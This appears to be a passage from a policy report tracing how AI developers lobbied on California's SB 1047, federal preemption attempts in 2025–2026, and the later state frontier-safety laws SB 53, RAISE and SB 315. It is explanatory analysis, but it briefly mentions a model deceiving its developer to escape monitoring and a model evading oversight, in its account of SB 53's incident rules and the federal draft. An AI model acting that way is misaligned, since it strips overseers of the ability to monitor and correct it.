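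They refused others, keeping the checks on cloud customers, the protection for contractors, the catch-all clause and the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days. The state's Government Operations Agency took over some of the abolished division's work, supervised by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

Not all the changes that summer favoured the industry. A California State Assembly committee analysis had proposed starting the audits in 2028, but the final bill set their start for 2026.

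On 21 August, in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the new version of the bill as "halfway" between its own proposal and the original. Dario Amodei wrote that the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, but that the company wasn't certain. He still worried that the state might overreach through the audits or court orders. He didn't ask Newsom to sign, but he did tell him that Anthropic, which the bill would cover, thought compliance was feasible.

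### Letters against the bill

Google told lawmakers that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The Markup also counts Microsoft, which sent a long letter, among the opponents. A year earlier, Microsoft had asked for a national agency that could refuse to license a model, a stronger power than any in the bill.

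In Meta's letter, Rob Sherman, a deputy chief privacy officer, said that the company shared Wiener's aims but that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because there were no agreed benchmarks for the safety tests it required. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* called this the first time Meta had publicly attacked state AI regulation. Meta sent the letter in June, a month after promising at Seoul to assess its own models for severe risks. The two positions are compatible if Meta thought it could design such tests but didn't want a court judging them, though that would still mean it accepted the duty only while nobody could enforce it.

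Trade associations went further in opposing the bill than most of the companies did. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that efforts to promote AI safety were critical, but that no amendment could fix SB 1047. The coalition sent Assembly members a *Floor Alert* (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024) before the vote that recommended a national approach and pointed to the voluntary commitments many of its members had made at the White House.

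OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August, the same day as Anthropic's second letter and a week before the Assembly voted. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that the company supported the bill's aim of developing frontier AI safely but opposed the bill because such rules belonged to the federal government. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener exaggerated slightly, because Kwon did object to giving enforcement to the attorney general and the new board. Kwon didn't call the audits, protocols or shutdown duty too heavy, and he proposed no amendments.

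### Musk and the employees

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and by then ran its competitor xAI, wrote in late August that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. xAI was building very large models and would have had to comply. Musk was also in a legal fight with OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and he may have welcomed the chance to disagree with it.

Some employees disagreed with their employers. In June more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google asked for stronger protection for whistleblowers, since existing law mostly protected people who reported illegal acts, and many AI risks weren't illegal. Legislators then expanded the whistleblower protections in SB 1047. They had also heard that departing OpenAI staff risked losing their shares if they didn't sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI has said that it dropped those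 terms.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned from OpenAI, told CalMatters that in 2022 Microsoft released an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the required approval. He thought SB 1047 would have prevented this or led someone to report it promptly, but that the bill didn't go far enough. After OpenAI came out against the bill, Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and was now opposing it. In September more than 100 current and former employees of the leading developers urged Newsom to sign the bill.

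In their letters, Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about the bill's whistleblower clauses, The Markup found. Anthropic, the developer friendliest to the bill, was the one that asked legislators to narrow them.

### Should Congress have gone first?

Kwon argued that weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security and that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with them. He said that states competing for the few available experts would weaken everyone's efforts. He also argued that differing state rules would slow American companies down, while federal rules would help the US stay ahead of China and lead on global standards. He thought states should work on problems such as deepfakes and biased hiring software.

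Some of this is persuasive, since a state attorney general has no staff of bioweapons scientists and no access to most classified intelligence. Amodei also wrote that the federal government might, in theory, be best placed to handle these risks, but he doubted that Congress would act in time.

Wiener also doubted that Congress would act. "I would love to have one unified, federal law", he told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, but he said Congress had not come close to passing one. In a letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who opposed the bill, Wiener (2024) wrote that Congress had passed no major technology law since the days of floppy disks, apart from the TikTok ban.

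Legislators had also tried to make the bill compatible with federal policy. Its audit rules and state guidance had to be consistent with those of the US AI Safety Institute, the federal testing body that later became CAISI. The bill would not have applied where it strictly conflicted with a federal contract. Congress could also have overridden it with a later law, although until then other states might have passed different laws.

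OpenAI could have strengthened its argument by naming a federal bill that would do the same job as SB 1047. Kwon wrote that members of Congress had presented bills "to regulate frontier AI models", and gave the Future of AI Innovation Act, which OpenAI had endorsed, as an example. He described that bill as giving congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute. The other two bills he said OpenAI supported dealt with research computing and education. He also cited the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, the White House commitments and President Biden's executive order. Of these, only the executive order had any binding provisions, and the Republican Party had promised that July to repeal it.

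OpenAI pointed to Congress but then supported nothing there that would have put a safety duty on developers. This is consistent with forum shifting by a company that wanted no rule at all, but also with a sincere wish for a federal law when Congress had none to offer. OpenAI could have shown which explanation was right by drafting a federal law itself.

### Open models, start-ups and vague duties

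Developers who publish their models' weights had the most specific complaint. Once a company has published the weights, it can't cut off people who misuse the model, and anyone can retrain a copy to remove the safeguards. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for a copy that someone else had fine-tuned for less than $10 million, according to the blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*. Meta argued that companies would stop sharing their models for fear of being held responsible for every use of them. Mozilla (2024), writing with the open-source groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face, predicted that the bill would directly harm researchers and small businesses that rely on open models.

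According to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, Wiener said he supported open source and that the bill wouldn't ban it. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that nobody would misuse a copy. But Meta was right that it would have made publishing the weights of a very powerful model riskier. If a model can help someone kill thousands of people, and a stranger can cheaply strip out its safeguards, a safety law probably should make its developer hesitate. The extra burden would have been modest for less dangerous models.

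Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, but the best open models are now Chinese.

More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter from Y Combinator saying that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener (2024) called this false. The claim came from a provision that made it perjury for a developer to lie to the state about its tests. Legislators later removed that provision. Few start-ups could afford a $100 million training run, but the bill might have hurt those that built on open models if larger companies stopped releasing them.

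The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) warned that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Lofgren warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California, and Kwon quoted her. Wiener called this a "tired argument" in Fortune (2024), because the bill would cover anyone who offered services to Californians, wherever they were based. A company could still have withheld its models from the state, as Altman had briefly suggested OpenAI might do in Europe. But Wiener noted that technology firms had also threatened to leave over California's 2018 privacy law but had stayed.

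Critics also called the duties too vague, since nobody had settled what "reasonable care" means for an AI model. Courts apply that standard to many other products, and every new technology raises the same question. The legislature added to the uncertainty in its final definition of a model "derivative." Read literally, the definition covered some copies that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune and left out those that cost less, presumably because of a drafting mistake.

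### The bill beside OpenAI's 2023 proposal

SB 1047 included counterparts to most of the measures that OpenAI's leaders had said an international authority should apply to the most powerful AI projects.

| What OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023 | What SB 1047 would have done |
|---|---|
| Cover only projects above a high threshold of capability or computing power | Cover only models above 10^26 operations and $100 million |
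| Inspect systems | Let the attorney general see full protocols and audit reports, with no inspectors |
| Require audits | Require an independent audit every year |
| Test for compliance with safety standards | Make developers test their own models under their own protocols |
| Restrict how widely a model is deployed | Forbid release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Set levels of security | Require reasonable protection against theft and misuse |
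| Track computing power and energy use | Make cloud companies identify very large customers, but not track energy |
| Focus on existential risk | Focus on mass casualties and damage of $500 million or more |
| Possibly limit how fast capability grows each year | Nothing similar |
| Nothing on shutdown, whistleblowers or penalties | Require all three |

The bill was clearly weaker on inspection and testing than OpenAI's leaders had asked for, and about as strong on audits and security. It also included duties they hadn't mentioned, but these don't seem to be why OpenAI opposed it, because Kwon didn't criticise them.

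OpenAI had two other, stronger grounds for objecting. Its leaders had written about superintelligence, while the bill would have covered models as little as one generation beyond GPT-4. They had also expected countries to legislate and had not mentioned states, so OpenAI could reject a California law without contradicting them, but not a similar law from Congress.

Kwon also quoted members of Congress whose view was almost the opposite of OpenAI's position in 2023. They thought the bill gave too much weight to extreme misuse and "hypothetical existential risks" and too little to present problems such as misinformation (Roll Call, 2024).

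### The votes and the veto

The California Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) gave mainly technical reasons. He argued that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. This second objection resembles OpenAI's argument in Brussels that risk depends on use. That argument makes sense for hiring software, but much less for a model that can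 help to design a pathogen, because such a model is dangerous in any setting.

Addressing Newsom's first objection would have required a broader law, which start-ups and open-source developers would have strongly opposed. Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had raised none of these objections while legislators could still change the text.

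Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress didn't act, and he disagreed with people who said the state had no role in national security risks from AI.

It is hard to establish whether lobbying decided the matter. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that, a few days before the veto, Newsom said the outcome on bills like this one depends on "who the last person on the call was". Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress from California had urged him to reject the bill. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that observers saw their opposition and lobbying by technology and venture capital firms as key factors. Marc Andreessen publicly thanked Newsom after the veto.

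Google spent more than $10.7 million on lobbying in California between July and September 2024, the largest quarterly total for any organisation in a decade, according to CalMatters (2024). Nearly $10 million went to two associations for publicity campaigns. But Google was also fighting a bill that would have made it pay news publishers, and it reported lobbying on more than 30 bills without dividing the spending among them, according to LAist. On 13 September, while SB 1047 was awaiting the governor's decision, Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor. The legislature had already voted on the bill, and no public record connects the money to the veto.

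Senator Scott Wiener said in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend a better approach, and their advice became the basis of SB 53, the narrower transparency law that California adopted in 2025.

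## The push to block state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump returned to the White House less than four months after Newsom's veto. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The White House then asked the public what to put in its national strategy, the AI Action Plan.

OpenAI's tone also changed. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said in Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* that the biggest risk might be "missing out on the opportunity". In 2024 OpenAI had told California to leave frontier safety to Congress. Congress had still passed no frontier safety law, and OpenAI now wanted the federal government to stop the states from acting.

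### Five answers to the White House

OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies share what they knew about risks and let federal agencies test their models, "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, participating companies would be protected from liability, including through preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI cited SB 1047, which had never become law, as an example of such a rule. It complained of 781 state AI bills that year and acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws.

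Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) called preemption "properly a federal prerogative" and asked for a national framework for frontier models focused on national security. The company wanted the government to develop voluntary evaluations. It also opposed broad disclosure duties and said developers should not be responsible for misuse by their customers.

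Anthropic (2025) didn't ask for preemption. It wanted the government to build its ability to test models, and to require developers to run tests if there was evidence of critical national security risks. Anthropic provided some of that evidence, reporting that its newest model had become better at tasks relevant to biological weapons.

Meta mostly defended its right to publish model weights. It also warned that differing state rules would raise costs, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Microsoft asked for electricity, public data and worker training, and supported laws against deepfake fraud.

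| Company | Preemption of state laws | Mandatory testing | International coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for rules on frontier model security | No, only voluntary testing | Spread American AI among friendly countries and ban Chinese AI hardware together |
| Google | Yes, for laws affecting frontier models | No, only voluntary evaluations | Shared standards, with testing by a developer's home government |
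| Meta | Complained about differing state rules | Not among its reported requests | No export controls on open models |
| Microsoft | Not among its reported requests | Not among its reported requests | Not among its reported requests |
| Anthropic | Didn't ask for it | Yes, if evidence showed critical risks | Agreements with other governments to stop chip smuggling |

There was a respectable argument for keeping tests voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body to which all five companies belonged, told the White House that the science of testing advanced models was "still nascent". A law that requires a test nobody knows how to run will either achieve little or give regulators a lot of discretion. But Anthropic, also a member, thought tests might have to become compulsory, so the state of the science didn't settle whether they should stay voluntary.

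On international coordination, OpenAI asked the government to represent American companies in standards bodies and to encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth safety and security policies". It didn't repeat its 2023 call for an authority with inspectors.

Google's idea was more developed. A developer would work with its home government on a narrow set of tests, and other countries would accept the results ("test once, run everywhere"). This would avoid duplicated work, and the home government often has the relevant secrets. But American testing was voluntary, so a country that accepted it in place of its own mandatory tests would be giving up a binding rule.

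Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that the word "safety" appeared once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions and not at all in Meta's. OpenAI's submission actually used it at least three times, including once in the name of the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic framed most of its concerns as matters of national security, perhaps because it thought the administration would listen to that.

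### Altman returns to the Senate

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to Congress for the first time in two years. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process". "I think that would be disastrous", Altman said, according to the committee's official transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

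In May 2023 he had recommended an agency that would license powerful models and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". The policy analyst Peter Wildeford compared the two answers in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*.

Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, came closest to asking Altman what had changed when he asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not, and that some policy was good but could easily go too far. He said that "as I have learned more about how the world works I am more afraid" of this, but did not say what he had learned.

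Cruz's question was loaded. Schatz said he knew of nobody on the Democratic side proposing European-style preapproval, and the EU doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. Cruz also compared SB 1047 to a "California DMV for AI model registration" and said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated". The bill contained no licensing requirement, and only the governor's veto had stopped it. The best-known American proposals for prior approval came from Altman, Microsoft and two senators in 2023.

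Altman also spent most of his answer on other things, such as limits on training data and obstacles to building data centres, so "disastrous" may not have been his considered view of licensing. He could have told Cruz that licences would be wrong for current models but right for much more powerful ones, which is roughly what he had told Mazie Hirono in 2023. But that distinction was becoming harder to rely on, because OpenAI had told the White House two months earlier that the American AI industry was approaching AGI, and Altman had wanted to license models approaching AGI.

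He was only slightly more open to weaker measures. He told Cruz that he was "nervous about standards being set too early", but that the government could adopt standards once the industry had worked them out. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, should set standards for AI, he said "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

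Brad Smith of Microsoft agreed with Altman, saying that the country had to be "very careful" about preapproval requirements, "including at state levels". His wording was milder than Altman's, but both men had moved about equally far from their 2023 calls for licensing.

### The ten-year moratorium

Three days after the hearing, House Republicans added an AI clause to President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The clause exempted general laws that treated AI like any other technology, and the version that passed the House also exempted laws with criminal penalties.

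The House clause went much further than OpenAI or Google had publicly asked for in March. The companies wanted to override state laws on frontier models, while the clause would also have stopped states from enforcing rules on hiring software or on chatbots for children. The House passed the bill containing the clause on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known about the AI clause and would have voted no.

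Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes that most bills need to end debate. The procedure excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget, so Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money. In his first version, states that regulated AI would have lost access to a $42 billion programme for building broadband networks. A later version added $500 million and attached the condition to that money.

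Split evenly among 50 states, $500 million is $10 million each, which a large state could easily refuse, while $42 billion is about $840 million each. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the later wording still put the older $42 billion at risk. If so, few states could have afforded to refuse.

In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. INCOMPAS, a trade association that includes all four companies, backed it publicly, as did Andreessen Horowitz. But Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, warned that a ban on state rules would hold AI back. At the May hearing, Altman had said he wasn't sure what a ten-year "learning period" for the states meant, but that a single light-touch federal approach sounded great.

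Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In the New York Times on 5 June, Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" and said that, without a federal plan, the country would get "the worst of both worlds", with the states unable to act and no national policy. He proposed a federal law requiring frontier developers to publish how they test their models and reduce their risks. He accepted that such a law could then replace state laws on the same subject, but objected to preempting them without a replacement. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, still described transparency standards as a crucial next step.

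The moratorium failed because of an objection from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for that kind of law and for child safety, but she abandoned the deal a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

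The vote margin overstates opposition to the moratorium, which had clearly lost by the time of the vote, when even Cruz voted to remove it. Three weeks later the administration published its Action Plan, which encouraged federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, according to AGORA's summary, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

### The case for one national standard

Developers have good reasons to prefer one federal law. People use the same frontier model in every state, and making a separate version for each is impractical. If one state sets the strictest rule, developers will probably follow it everywhere, which lets that state's legislators decide for people who can't vote for them. If two states set incompatible rules, developers can't comply with both by following the strictest one.

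Compliance also burdens small companies more than large ones. Suppose that ten states adopt different reporting rules and that complying with each state's rules takes two full-time lawyers. Google could easily absorb the cost of twenty more lawyers, but a start-up might have fewer than twenty engineers. OpenAI had already argued, in opposing SB 1047, that the federal government has the relevant expertise. In 2025 it added that states would find it easier to enforce their laws against American companies than against Chinese ones. The federal government would have some of the same trouble, though it can at least restrict imports.

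As a precedent, Cruz told the hearing that Congress had passed a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes in 1998, and that it had kept state laws from stifling online commerce. The original moratorium actually lasted three years, and Congress kept renewing it. It was also much narrower, since states could still regulate what companies did online.

The number of state AI bills is a weaker argument for preemption than it sounds, because most bills die and many of the rest concern subjects such as deepfakes or state agencies' own use of AI. OpenAI cited 781 bills, and the count had reached 893 within days, according to The Verge Today (2025). The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that states adopted in 2025. When OpenAI and Google asked for preemption in March 2025, no state had a law on the safety of frontier models.

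Many state officials from both parties opposed the moratorium. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress against it in May 2025, followed by 260 state legislators and then 17 Republican governors. They argued that states had already protected people from deepfakes and fraudulent calls while Congress had done little, and that the federal government shouldn't cancel those protections without replacing them. Many Republicans also disliked Washington overruling the states. Biometric Update's *Calls for national standards grow as US AI Action Plan takes shape* reports that the state legislatures' conference had already told the White House that "intergovernmental collaboration is essential".

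These arguments are compatible, since one good federal law would be better than 50 different state laws, which may still be better than no law at all. The dispute was mostly about what would happen after state laws were preempted but before a federal law passed, and whether the companies would still want a federal law once the state rules were gone.

### What the developers would put in the gap

Forum shifting is easier to defend if a company supports a binding rule at the level it prefers. In March 2025 neither OpenAI nor Google did. OpenAI wrote that developers should follow "common-sense technical standards" and be "held accountable when they don't", but its proposal was optional and included no penalties. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a libertarian research group, told The Verge that the proposal "confuses me a little bit", though he generally favours preemption and later worked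 on the Action Plan. OpenAI hadn't suggested any federal law to replace the state ones.

The best defence of OpenAI's proposal is that it would have protected only participating companies, so a company that refused to let the government test its models would have remained subject to state law. That incentive might have brought in more companies than a pledge would. But a participating company could apparently have stopped cooperating at any time, and OpenAI didn't say whether it would then lose the protection.

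Google asked for a national framework, but the measures it described for frontier models were voluntary. Microsoft had proposed detailed binding rules in 2023, but Smith didn't mention them when Cruz asked about prior approval. Anthropic had the clearest alternative to state laws, a transparency law with the possibility of mandatory tests later, and it alone of the three opposed preempting state laws before Congress adopted a replacement.

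One of the March submissions quoted by Axios (2025) asked for a moratorium on state laws about frontier development "until national standards are adopted". Companies that benefited from the moratorium would have had little reason to hurry those standards along, and could have lobbied against them indefinitely. A developer that wants federal rules loses nothing by asking for them in the same bill as the preemption.

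### The executive order of December 2025

In late 2025 Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some of their broadband money. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones, and told his advisers to draft a law for Congress. The draft was supposed to leave in place state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

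The order put no duties on developers. It also couldn't cancel a state law, as OpenAI's footnote had implied nine months earlier. An order mostly instructs the president's own staff, who need authority from Congress or the courts to do anything more. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal preemption move since, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A court fight over Colorado's AI law has become the test case, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains.

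The order may still have deterred some states, since a small state might drop a bill if passing it meant a lawsuit and the loss of broadband money. Meanwhile, industry-funded super PACs were campaigning for a national law. But New York signed a frontier safety law about a week after the order, and Illinois followed in 2026.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 two members of Congress, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft that came closer to the trade developers had said they wanted. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

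Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks explaining how they judge whether a model could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, how they protect its weights, and how they manage the risks of using it internally, including the risk that it evades oversight. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that outsiders would audit the largest developers twice a year. Penalties for violations could reach $1 million a day. At that rate, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would pay $365 million over a full year, or about 1.8% of its revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%.

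| Attempt | State laws affected | Duration | Federal duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed at AI | Ten years | None |
| Blackburn and Cruz's compromise, June 2025 | The same, with exceptions for child safety and artists | Five years | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Those the administration chose to challenge | No end date | None |
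| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models | Three years | Published frameworks, audits and fines |

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. Roll Call noted that the draft doesn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. California would also lose its law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

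Critics thought the states would give up too much. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". This would matter if models change quickly, because for three years a state could not respond to a new danger in how developers build them. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported, and unions and consumer groups also objected.

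Industry groups also opposed the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* calls it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reports that civil society and labour groups oppose it too. Industry groups represent many kinds of companies, which could object to many parts of a 269-page bill, so their opposition doesn't prove that any particular developer wanted preemption without duties. But they opposed the draft even though it offered a single national standard for building frontier models, with duties close to what the leading developers already did voluntarily.

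The same week, Trump signed another order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. OpenAI submitted its next model, GPT-6 Astra, for review. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman noted that the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it". The White House didn't plan to publish the framework for the reviews, so outsiders couldn't check what the government had tested. By then, OpenAI had published a blueprint for federal rules. The bills that followed in the autumn left state laws in place.

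## State transparency laws and campaign money, 2025 and 2026

While Congress argued over whether to override state AI laws, three states passed new ones. Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, and JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Each law turns some of the developers' voluntary promises into legal duties, but none lets a state stop a company from releasing a model. Over the same months, AI executives and investors put tens of millions of dollars into congressional elections, and one of their main targets was a legislator who had written the RAISE Act.

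### What SB 53 requires

Scott Wiener based SB 53 on the June 2025 report of Newsom's expert group. California State Assembly staff called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

The law, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the same developer. Most of the duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces the risk, how it protects the model's weights and how it manages models used only internally. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The company must follow its framework. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments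 and say how far outside evaluators took part.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Developers may not punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic risk. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework.

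A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005%, far below the EU's maximum. Fines for several violations would add up, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a large developer's plans.

SB 53 requires a developer to keep the promises in its current framework, but the developer writes the framework itself and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause training would apparently have been lawful under those terms.

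The definition of an incident is narrow too. Developers must report stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed, or if the event amounts to a catastrophe. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which injured nobody, probably didn't have to be reported unless it involved such deception.

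Some of these gaps came from late amendments. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill required annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the audits "to address opposition concerns". They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

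### New York and Illinois

Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated for months and signed the bill only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

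Like California, New York dropped the audit requirement from its bill. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the requirement was "quietly stripped after months of negotiations featuring heavy industry influence". Hochul signed the bill soon after Trump's executive order against state AI laws, so industry wasn't the only source of pressure.

Illinois brought back the audit requirement with SB 315, the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by the Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Auditors will check whether a company meets its own standards, so a company with easy standards could still pass, but companies will no longer be able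 to simply declare that they are following their frameworks.

DLA Piper (2026) found the laws very similar in scope and substance apart from the audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois also reserves AI regulation to the state, as California does for the catastrophic risks of frontier models. The table compares the laws with the licence that Sam Altman described to the Senate in 2023.

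| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | SB 315 | Altman's 2023 licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Not mentioned |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | Yes |
| Test that a model must pass before release | No | No | No | Yes |
| Power to stop a release | No | No | No | Yes, by refusing or revoking the licence |
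| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Not mentioned |

The state laws let the developer decide whether a model is safe enough and require it to tell the public how it decided, whereas a licensing system would leave that decision to a regulator. Legislators had some reason to start with transparency, because there were no agreed safety tests. Published frameworks and audits might also give a later licensing agency material to build on.

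The sponsors don't think their laws are enough. In September 2026, after reports of AI agents hacking companies, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. Its five signatories, including Wiener and the two Illinois sponsors, wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. They added that it shouldn't replace government action, which they expected to be too slow. The sponsors of the three binding laws were therefore asking for a voluntary agreement, which might run into the antitrust problem that Felstead described.

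### Where the developers stood

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after legislators narrowed it. By then the bill no longer required audits, so the endorsement does not show whether the company would have accepted them. Audits had been one of Amodei's worries about SB 1047.

Anthropic was less enthusiastic about New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025, co-founder Jack Clark complained that it could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical breaches and endanger smaller companies. The second complaint was weak because the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Anthropic welcomed the weaker version of the bill in December. In 2026 it supported SB 315, including the audit requirement.

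In August 2025 Chris Lehane of OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom without naming SB 53, the state's AI transparency bill. He asked California to treat developers as complying with its rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already agreed to both, so it would not have had to do anything new.

SB 53 contains a smaller concession of this kind. The state may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard if it is about as strict as California's. A company that chooses this option and then breaks the federal standard also breaks state law. When Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI praised it for opening a path to harmonisation with federal rules.

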